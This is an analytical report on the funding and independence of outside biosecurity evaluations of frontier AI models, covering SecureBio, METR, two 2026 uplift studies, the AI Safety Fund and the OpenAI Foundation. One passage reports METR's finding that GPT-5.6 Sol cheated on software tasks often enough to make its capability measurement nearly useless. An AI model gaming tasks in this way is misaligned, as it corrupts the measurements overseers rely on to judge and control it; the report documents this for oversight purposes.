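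*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an assessor as independent only if it can keep testing successive models and can look hard for faults without risking its access. SecureBio has met both conditions with OpenAI so far. But it might overcorrect, since an assessor that people suspect of being too friendly has a reason to sound severe.

The criticism was also fairly easy for OpenAI to accept. SecureBio did not tell OpenAI to delay a release in either its GPT-5.5 report or its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol findings. The situation would be much harder if an assessor thought a model should not launch at all, and the public record of these two assessments gives no indication of how either side would behave then.

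### The rules assessors set themselves

Because outsiders can't see the drafts, assessors try to earn trust by publishing rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent assessment. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an assessor should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally examine its internal workings too. The assessor also needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and should decide for itself what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

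The GPT-5.5 assessment seems to have met most of these conditions. Whether one week is enough time is debatable, but SecureBio told readers where refusals had limited its analysis. However, AEF-1 is a standard for assessors, so it doesn't solve the problem with the system card. A developer can follow every term of its agreement with SecureBio and still write a flattering summary.

SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Under its principles, which build on AEF-1, SecureBio controls the analysis and writing, refuses pay that depends on results, and does not let developers veto unfavourable findings. It also promises to say whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, and to correct its reports if it finds errors or changes its mind.

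SecureBio promises to publish only where it considers disclosure appropriate or, as it says elsewhere, "when necessary and helpful". Some discretion is unavoidable because the details of a biological result can be dangerous. But the public sees only some of SecureBio's assessments as a result, and can't know whether the unpublished ones were more or less favorable.

Apollo Research bans other grants and investments from the organisations it assesses, but SecureBio's published principles contain no similar ban. Apollo's ban has mattered more since January 2026, when it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can take investors. Apollo also bars employees with a financial interest in a developer from assessing that developer, and turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

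METR, the nonprofit that tests whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, goes furthest to stay financially independent of developers. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes mostly from donations by foundations and individuals, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it has been unable to mitigate.

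METR uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses. Whether that matters depends on how easily the companies could stop providing it. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the assessor's control for as long as it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them.

Although METR refused payment, it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR (2026) found that the model cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating made METR's main measurement almost useless. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure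 and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

OpenAI reviewed and approved the report. METR says the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight.

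That warning is probably more useful than a general statement of principle, because it tells readers what the developer could have done in this case. SecureBio's rule that developers cannot hide unfavourable findings is stronger as written, but readers can't tell whether its agreement with OpenAI guarantees it. Such agreements need to settle more than who controls publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

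### Whether the reports say who paid

SecureBio promises to disclose funding, or the lack of it, in all its public reports. OpenAI covered the costs of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5, but SecureBio's report criticising the model, as posted on its newsletter, has no funding statement. OpenAI doesn't mention the payment in its account of the work either.

SecureBio has not kept the payment secret, and it may have written the report before it made the promise. The page that sets out SecureBio's principles lists GPT-5.6 Sol as its most recent assessment, so the page dates from after the GPT-5.5 work. SecureBio could still easily add a sentence to the older report.

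It is less clear whether SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol was a second paid assessment or an unpaid one. In its online summary, SecureBio thanks OpenAI's Preparedness Team for the opportunity to test the model but doesn't mention funding, and neither does OpenAI's section on the assessment. A disclosure would naturally go in the full technical report, which the summary links to, but far more people are likely to read the summary.

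SecureBio does both paid and unpaid assessments. If every report stated who had paid, outsiders could eventually check whether SecureBio describes similar results more gently when the developer pays. They would need many reports, and the models would differ in other ways, but the comparison would still be better evidence than any assessor's assurance about its own independence.

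## Who paid for the studies of whether AI helps beginners in biology, and what did they find?

Two uplift studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Beginners with AI did no better overall than beginners with only the internet in a laboratory trial, but did several times better in a study of computer-based tasks. The developers' industry association helped pay for the laboratory trial, the one with the more reassuring result. That is a reason to check how the researchers ran it, although most of the details are in their favour.

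### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. Three of the five tasks, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, were "core" tasks because making a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three. The virus used in the trial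 was harmless.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row, the main result, represents four people with AI and five without. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time.

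The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also finished it about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant, at 80% against 63%. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so one significant result could be due to chance.

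Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect is unlikely. The AI group also got further before giving up or running out of time. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group.

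Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

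### The computer-based study

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, ran the other study with SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, each working either only with AI or only without it.

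Beginners with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This slightly exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of scores. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a big improvement.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI also outscored experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert baseline. But the models alone often scored higher than beginners using AI. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while beginners using AI scored 25.3%.

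People without AI scored slightly higher than people with it on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the need for AI. They had also accidentally omitted a required part of the question from the instructions, so this result deserves little weight.

### Why both results can be right

The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. A beginner can get full marks on a written question by copying a model's answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, they have to use the answer to keep cells alive for days, and one mistake can ruin the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, interprets them as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

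The main laboratory result also required success at three difficult tasks, so a moderate benefit on each could easily fail to show up. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, the rates in the table would imply that about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would complete all three. The actual figures were higher, presumably because capable participants tended to succeed at more than one task. So few people completed all three that a difference of one or two could reverse which group did better.

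Computer work and laboratory work overlap, so the difference between them doesn't fully explain the results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined notebooks and AI conversations from the Active Site trial, looking at the DNA assembly task. Participants in that task had to choose the right fragments on a computer before touching any equipment. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

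About half of these participants went wrong before their laboratory skills could matter, on the kind of problem where AI should have helped. In the Scale AI study, people with AI scored 78% on a coding task involving DNA fragments, compared with 17% for those without. The tasks were different, and Scale AI's participants could program, so they may have been better at using a model. Some had also tested language models before. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of its AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, even though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped the model identify the problem.

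Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial, and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a current model. It also did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

The reanalysis came from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and SecureBio has a position in this debate. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that lab inexperience is a weak defence against misuse. Still, the notebook evidence is specific enough that another team with access to the records could check it.

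### Who paid for the laboratory trial

The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it and Sentinel Bio were funding a large laboratory study of whether AI helps non-experts. This was the Active Site trial, for which Hong and colleagues list both organizations as funders, along with the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The trial's design closely matches the announcement, but the Forum described giving participants a single leading model, whereas Active Site let them use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

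In a post published by METR (2026), co-author Luca Righetti put the cost at $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues don't say how much came from each funder.

According to Hong and colleagues, Active Site consulted the funders on parts of the design, but the funders had no authority over the design or how the researchers carried it out. Hong and colleagues also thank 15 named employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. The models ran without safety classifiers, which presumably required the developers' cooperation. Participants therefore faced fewer obstacles than the public would, which made the trial a harder test for the developers.

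The arrangements for publication are more questionable. The Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the results to decide whether and when to release them. Hong and colleagues report that the board authorised publication, but also that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, both funders, each had a representative on it. The board was therefore not fully independent of its funders, although two seats out of ten don't amount to a veto and it is sensible to review biological research for dangerous details.

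Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests. They disclose their grants plainly but separately, as researchers often do, so someone who read only the declaration would not learn that an association of AI developers had helped pay for a trial of its members' models.

### Who paid for the computer-based study

In their acknowledgements, Zhang and colleagues thank staff at Scale AI and SecureBio but name no funder. The simplest explanation is that the two organisations covered the costs themselves. Scale AI certainly contributed the labour of its red team and volunteer engineers, and the study ran on its platform.

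Both organisations sell to AI developers, so neither is independent of them. In June 2025 Meta also agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion. The main models in the study came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all compete with Meta. There is no sign that this affected the results, but readers should know about it, and a short funding statement would have helped.

Their interests also differ. A developer might gain from a finding that its model is harmless, while a company that sells safety testing might gain from the opposite finding. Jasper Götting of SecureBio co-wrote the Scale AI study and also sat on the committee that decided which Active Site participants had attended enough sessions. Scale AI also helped with Active Site's operations. This overlap makes it hard to attribute the studies' different results to two rival groups.

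### How a funder could influence a study without touching the data

Active Site took two standard precautions against bias. It recorded the trial's main outcome and methods before participants began (preregistration), and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them (blinding). Participants knew whether they had AI. Zhang and colleagues do not mention preregistration in their methods, but the staff who collected data could not see the results until the end, or the answers to any questions that were not already public.

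These precautions work well against some kinds of influence. After the trial ended, Active Site lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original figure, because it had given participants too little DNA to reach that figure. The researchers were still blinded when they made this change, so they could not have known which group it would help. They also replaced their planned statistical test before unblinding, because it was unsuitable for such small numbers.

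Preregistration does much less to stop a funder from influencing the choice of task. A funder who hoped for a reassuring result could encourage researchers to pick a goal that almost nobody would reach, and preregistration would only record that goal. Almost nobody reached the goal in Active Site's study, but this was probably an accident. Active Site had assumed that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would finish, and the outside forecasters also expected far more successes than there were.

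The choice of task favoured AI in the Scale AI study. SecureBio had built most of the tests, and leading models were already known to outscore experts on some of them. Beginners could be expected to gain something from a tool that could often answer the questions by itself. The study's contribution was to measure how much of the models' ability beginners could use.

Sample size is probably the easiest thing for a funder to influence, because it depends directly on the budget. A small trial will often find no significant difference even when a real one exists. Active Site recruited about 75 people per group, as planned, but success rates were so low that the trial had too little statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They published their original assumptions,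 so outsiders can see how far the plan fell short.

A funder that supplies the model could provide an old version or one that refuses too much, and graders who don't know which group they are judging wouldn't notice. In both studies, participants could switch between rival companies' models, which makes it difficult for any one developer to bias the result. A trial that a developer commissions on its own model wouldn't have that protection.

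The timing of publication is harder to control, because preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish by a certain date. A funder that wanted to delay bad news could ask for a longer safety review, although the Forum had announced Active Site's trial publicly, so people would have asked questions if no results had appeared. Active Site finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Six months is reasonable for a complicated trial but a long time in AI. Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

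The headline leaves the most room for judgement, because the same data could be used to say that AI didn't help or that it probably helped a little. For the three core tasks, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group in the raw results, but the combined statistical model estimated it at 1.32 times. Preregistration is useful here because it shows that the researchers had chosen the raw comparison as the main result and devised the combined model afterwards. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports both the lack of a significant difference and the signs of a modest benefit, which seems fair.

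Zhang and colleagues were less careful with one of their headline claims. They write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, that figure is the share of participants who gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who never commented on it either way. This matters because they use the figure to argue that current safeguards barely work.

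### Later trials by developers

Since the Active Site trial, Anthropic has reported results from trials with experts. PhD-level biologists using Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction exercise as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial reported with Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI averaged 0.64 and those without it averaged 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

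These results are less reassuring than those of the trial that the developers' association helped fund, so a developer's own study does not always play down the danger. But they cover only planning and written protocols, and an expert with a better plan may still fail in the laboratory, as many of Active Site's beginners did. Anthropic also controls both the trials and the reports.

Righetti wants further laboratory trials about twice a year, possibly with pooled money from AI companies. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run them, since the first trial took four people more than a year. He expects trials with experts to be harder still. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study predicted that only 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026. They made that prediction before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of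 the AI group's failures in the first trial began with bad advice that newer models no longer give.

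## Is a fund filled by several developers independent of them?

Righetti wants AI companies to pool money for more laboratory trials. A *pooled fund* has several contributors and chooses the recipients itself. Developers already have one, the AI Safety Fund, which helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test. It is fairly independent of any single developer but much less independent of developers as a group, especially since 2025, when their association took over running it.

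### Who contributed and who was in charge

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund in October 2023, three months after they introduced their association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial funding at more than $10 million. Some of that came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum published only the total, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies or these philanthropists paid for most of it.

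The companies had also pledged at the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report flaws in their models, and the Forum called the fund an important part of fulfilling that pledge.

At first, the companies had the fund run by the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that had mostly worked on subjects like climate, food systems and public health. The separation was never complete, because the plan also included an advisory committee for Meridian with experts from AI companies among its members.

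Still, the grant money doesn't seem to have passed through the Forum's accounts. The Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, republished by the nonprofit data site Siviq, shows $2 million in membership dues and no grants paid, although the fund had announced its first round of grants that April.

### How the fund chose projects

The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. Inviting researchers is quick, and few people can do this work, but invitations give whoever draws up the list a lot of influence.

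The fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. This made grantees more independent in one way, since they didn't have to ask a developer for early access. But they could find problems only after launch, when a developer has less reason to act on them.

In November 2024 the AI Safety Fund opened its second round to all eligible applicants. Its call for biosecurity proposals, *RFP* (2024), suggested six topics. Four involved measuring danger, such as whether a model could help someone hide from the laboratories they hired that they were making a weapon, or help them operate biological design tools. The other two were removing dangerous knowledge from models and making the safeguards on downloadable models harder to strip out.

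The fund expected to support eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity, at $350,000 to $600,000 each. No project could last more than a year. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign the fund's standard grant agreement. Reviewers would consider, among other things, each project's likely impact, the team's track record and the plan for handling dangerous findings.

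The fund also preferred that grantees release their work openly, and asked those who wanted to limit access to justify it. That is a better starting point for a researcher than the approval clause in OpenAI's sample contract, though the grant agreement may have contained its own restrictions.

The fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. The promise is useful, but it protects only critics who want to work on a topic the fund will support.

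Of more than 100 proposals, 11 received grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts their total at just over $5.2 million, an average of about $475,000.

### The biology grants

The Virology Capabilities Test is the fund's best-known product. SecureBio wrote its 322 questions, many of which require the model to interpret original photographs or microscope images. The results have been uncomfortable for the fund's contributors, since their models now easily outscore the experts. The companies' support for the test suggests that they wanted more than reassuring research.

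The developers did need the test, however, because they have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and a hard, credible virology exam helps all of them do that. Sharing the cost was cheaper than each company commissioning its own.

Nemesys Insights, a private company, received money for a similar project on bacteria. It wrote about 1,000 prompts based on the steps an attacker would have to take, so that a developer could see which steps a model helped with most. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said that the dataset and the research papers would come out after a review for dangerous information, and it used the same words in its annual report six months later. A review is sensible here, but until it ends, outsiders can't judge whether the prompts are any good.

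The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists the 11 winners of the open round. Two of the project titles are plainly about biology. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting "protein mimetic biothreats", which presumably means proteins designed to behave like known dangerous ones. Faculty AI, a British company, is automating red-teaming for biosecurity risks.

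Two more grants are probably about biology, judging by who received them. SecureBio is building tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, is writing benchmarks for experimental design. Nemesys also won another grant, but that project appears to be about industrial control systems.

The Forum did not publish the size of each grant. If all four biology grants fell within the range in the call, they totaled between $1.4 million and $2.4 million.

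### What pooling changes

A pooled grant removes the most direct kind of pressure, the fear of losing a particular client. A grantee who embarrasses OpenAI annoys only one of several contributors, and the other companies are its competitors and might not mind. The philanthropists' money further dilutes each company's influence.

Apollo Research's behaviour suggests that assessors see pooled money differently from a single company's. Although Apollo has a policy against accepting grants from the organisations it assesses, it is one of the 11 winners, for a project on detecting AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. It may have adopted the policy after it applied. But if it thinks the policy doesn't cover pooled money, pooling lets an assessor accept industry money that it would refuse from a single company.

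Pooling money from several developers does little to make a fund independent of them where they all want the same thing. Nearly every project the fund has described is about what models can do or how to make them safer. These are important questions that the developers want answered. They have less reason to want a study of whether they keep their own safety promises, whether they released a particular model too early, or whether the thresholds they set for themselves are too lax. No contributor would have to veto such a study, because a call for technical research would not attract the proposal.

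The contributors may also share an interest in putting other companies at a disadvantage. The call's topic on downloadable models is legitimate, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. But research showing that this problem is hard to solve would probably hurt companies that rely on releasing such models more than it would hurt the four contributors, whose most capable models are closed.

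The grantees' results may still be right. The influence would leave some questions unstudied, and those gaps are much harder to spot than a biased result.

### What changed when Meridian closed

Meridian announced on 12 May 2025 that it was shutting down, although the Forum dates the announcement to June. The Meridian Institute (2025) said it had run out of money and blamed its shrinking pipeline of work, recent policy shifts and a difficult funding environment for American nonprofits. The same funding shortage that made nonprofits look for new donors therefore helped close the intermediary between the developers and the researchers they were funding.

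A notice on the AI Safety Fund's website said that the Forum would take over, and presented as advantages the Forum's "close connection" to leading developers and its ability to match research spending to emerging safety priorities. Meridian had no special expertise in AI, while the Forum's staff talk to the companies all the time, so they probably know better which tests are missing. But that close connection was also the reason to have an outside manager.

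The Forum is a trade association under US tax law. It doesn't lobby, but its members fund and control it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, its board consists of representatives of the member companies, and its tax filing says that each voting member appoints one director. The four founders, Amazon and Meta each have a seat. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024 and are not listed as contributors to the fund. At least four of the six directors named in the annual report work in policy or public affairs. Part of their job is to protect their employers' reputations, though they may still be good at overseeing research grants.

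The Forum once planned to seek more outside input. In a 2024 version of *Our mission*, it said that a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field would also inform its work. The current version doesn't mention such a board.

An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page said that Meridian administered the fund independently. On the current page, the Forum says that it manages the fund directly. It still calls the research independent, and grantees may well work independently once they have the money.

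It isn't clear how much the change affected the 2025 grants. Proposals were due on 20 January, almost four months before Meridian's announcement, so Meridian may have finished much of the reviewing by then. The Forum made the awards in November. It described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers or say who made the final decision. The list of winners gives no obvious cause for concern, since it includes SecureBio, which has since criticised GPT-5.5 in public.

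Future grants will be a better test, because the Forum will run the whole process. It says it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". That could be an efficient way to use a small sum, but it also suggests that the Forum will choose the bottlenecks, whereas researchers in the open round could propose topics that weren't on the list.

The Forum already strongly influences how the industry handles biological risk. Since late 2024 it has published guidance on the types of biological test, how much of the results to make public, and the threshold at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Its members helped shape that guidance, and the Forum now also decides who gets the fund's money to build tests. A researcher who disagreed with the industry's threshold would have to ask for a grant from the same association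 that published it.

The simplest remedy would be for the Forum to hire another outside manager. Otherwise, it could publish the names of its reviewers, say whether company employees vote on grants, and report how much each contributor gave. None of these steps would cost much.

### Grantees that also sell to the contributors

Some of the fund's grantees, including SecureBio and Apollo, also work for the companies that finance it. This is hard to avoid, because a fund that excluded all their suppliers would have to turn away some of the best applicants.

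The overlap makes it harder to see how much an assessor depends on developers. In a list of SecureBio's funders, the Forum, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation would look like three separate sources of income. But OpenAI contributed to the fund, and the foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares. If OpenAI ran into serious financial trouble, income from all three could fall at once. An assessor that wants to limit its reliance on the industry should probably add up all such income and publish it as a share of its total income.

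Grant-funded work can also become a product, as the Virology Capabilities Test did. This gives grantees a commercial reason to build what developers will want later, even if nobody at the fund asks for it. The result may still be valuable, as that test has been. But a nonprofit choosing between a test that five companies would use and a study that none of them wants can easily see that the test will lead to more work.

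### Whether there is any money left

There is no public sign that anyone has refilled the fund. In 2023 the contributors called their $10 million "initial funding", which suggested that more might follow. The Frontier Model Forum refers only to "remaining funds" on its current page. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its documents and news, runs to at least July 2026 but includes nothing about the fund after the December 2025 grants.

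The Forum's annual report calls the fund a $12 million initiative, which is only weak evidence that the fund received additional money. The Forum still used the phrase "over $10 million" when it announced the grants the same month, and both descriptions could refer to the same sum.

The two rounds of grants add up to about $9.2 million. The Forum's executive director says in the annual report that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through the fund. The difference may be running costs or other projects. If the fund's total was $12 million, less than $2 million is left, which would pay for three to five more projects at the grant size in the 2024 call.

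The Forum could not easily refill the fund from its own budget, since its operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million. The money would have to come from new contributions, and some of the most likely contributors have another project to pay for. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies were planning their own safety standards body, which would have no government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. That body may have nothing to do with research grants, but it will compete for the same companies' attention.

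The fund was small even when it was full. METR, a mid-sized nonprofit, took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That spending was almost as much as the fund has awarded in its two rounds, which it divided into 23 grants on topics ranging from viruses to synthetic images. The fund's first round was worth no more than Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to SecureBio.

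Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio three years of general support, whereas the fund's 2024 call offered money for a single project of a year or less. The shorter grant is enough to build a good test, but not to keep a team together while it looks for its next grant. Some people have proposed a fund that would pay for whole assessments, but it would need far more money than this one has ever had.

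## What has the OpenAI Foundation promised, and how separate is it from the company?

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than the AI Safety Fund ever had. It has pledged $25 billion, but it has not said how much will go to biosecurity rather than to medicine or other risks from AI. It is legally separate from OpenAI the company, though most of its directors also sit on the company's board and almost all its wealth is in the company's shares.

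### How much it has promised

The $25 billion pledge dates from October 2025, when OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The money is for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", the foundation's term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. A month later OpenAI still declined to give details, according to the *Chronicle*'s *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

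In March 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Some of this counts towards the $25 billion, so adding the two figures would count some money twice. The headline of Beaty's news story, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026), could mislead readers about the money's purpose because it mentions only jobs that AI might destroy, which was one of the four areas.

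By mid-2026 the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme. The grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

The foundation has been more specific about medicine. In April it announced its first $100 million of life science grants, for work on Alzheimer's disease. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. One recipient will test how well AI predicts drug absorption, another will try to publish records from failed drug programmes, and a third will collect data for personalised cancer vaccines. Better drug development might help in a pandemic, and some of the money is for epidemiological data, but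 none of these three projects is about preventing or detecting an attack.

| Sum | Announced | Status when announced | Share for biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | October 2025 | Pledged, with no timetable | Not stated |
| At least $1 billion | March 2026 | Planned for the following year | Not stated |
| $100 million | April 2026 | Grants for Alzheimer's research | None |
| More than $130 million | Mid-2026 | Grants not yet final | One of four areas |
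| More than $125 million | September 2026 | Grants for health data | Little or none |

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away little money until this year. It made $7.5 million in grants in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 money went to 208 community organisations, including a youth orchestra in Pittsburgh that wanted to explore an app for recording rehearsals.

Grantmaking has since sped up a great deal. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the New York Times, says that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to December and has paid out several hundred million dollars. If those commitments are the ones Taylor had in mind, the foundation approved the full amount of its first-year target early. But it still has to pay much of the money, and the $1 billion covers at most 4% of the larger pledge.

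### How much is for biosecurity

Nobody outside the foundation can work this out from what it has published. It does publish some lists of recipients. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 community nonprofits that share $50 million, which the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* counts as part of the $1 billion. Zaremba promised details of the resilience grants "soon", but on 1 October the resilience link on the foundation's home page still led to his strategy post. In late November, none of the ten latest headlines on its news page was about biosecurity grants.

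Recipients can announce grants themselves, as SecureBio did with its $17.2 million. If that grant is part of the $130 million, it makes up about 13% of the total. An even split among the four areas would give biosecurity about $33 million, roughly a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to direct to the field in 2026. The foundation has given no reason to expect an even split, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

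The list of causes has also grown since March, when Taylor named three initial areas for AI resilience. Zaremba later added cybersecurity. He also described AI's effects on the economy as part of the broader resilience agenda, although the foundation runs its economic work as a separate programme. Biosecurity therefore shares the $25 billion with several other causes, and medicine may receive most of it.

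Still, just over 1% of $25 billion would match all the biosecurity grants that Coefficient Giving reports having made. For a nonprofit that sequences wastewater, the size of the pledge matters much less than whether the foundation sets aside a definite part of it for biosecurity, and for how many years.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

Zaremba argues that attackers could use AI to create many kinds of biological threat, so society should favour defences that don't depend on knowing which one is coming. He divides the work into prevention, detection and defence.

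Prevention means making it harder for an attacker to get expertise, equipment and materials, for example by screening DNA orders. Detection means finding and tracking new outbreaks early, for instance with metagenomic sequencing. Defence includes protective equipment, systems that clean indoor air, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs.

Most of this work would help no matter which company's model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. That is an advantage over improving the safeguards on OpenAI's own models, which does nothing about a rival's model or one that anyone can download. The three kinds of work also complement each other. Air cleaning can slow an outbreak before anyone notices it, and early detection gives people more time to put on respirators.

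Medical countermeasures fit the strategy less well, because most vaccines and many drugs work against only one pathogen or a few related ones. The foundation could avoid this problem by funding drugs that work against whole families of viruses, or methods for making a new vaccine quickly.

The strategy also covers early detection and indoor air cleaning, which are among the areas Coefficient Giving has moved away from. Nonprofits in those areas have good reason to welcome it, though some could end up replacing one dominant donor with another.

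Prevention is the part of the strategy most closely tied to the company's products. Funding DNA screening does not hurt OpenAI's business, but a capable chatbot is itself a source of expertise. Someone who takes prevention seriously might therefore conclude that OpenAI's models should refuse more requests or launch later. A grantmaker could avoid such awkward conclusions by funding more work on sewage monitoring and air filters, which is also worthwhile.

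The foundation does say it wants outsiders to examine AI models. Zaremba writes that independent institutions should evaluate the models' safety, and compares these institutions to Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products when electricity was new and dangerous. If the foundation funds such institutions, they will be judging the company that the foundation's wealth depends on.

### Who runs the foundation

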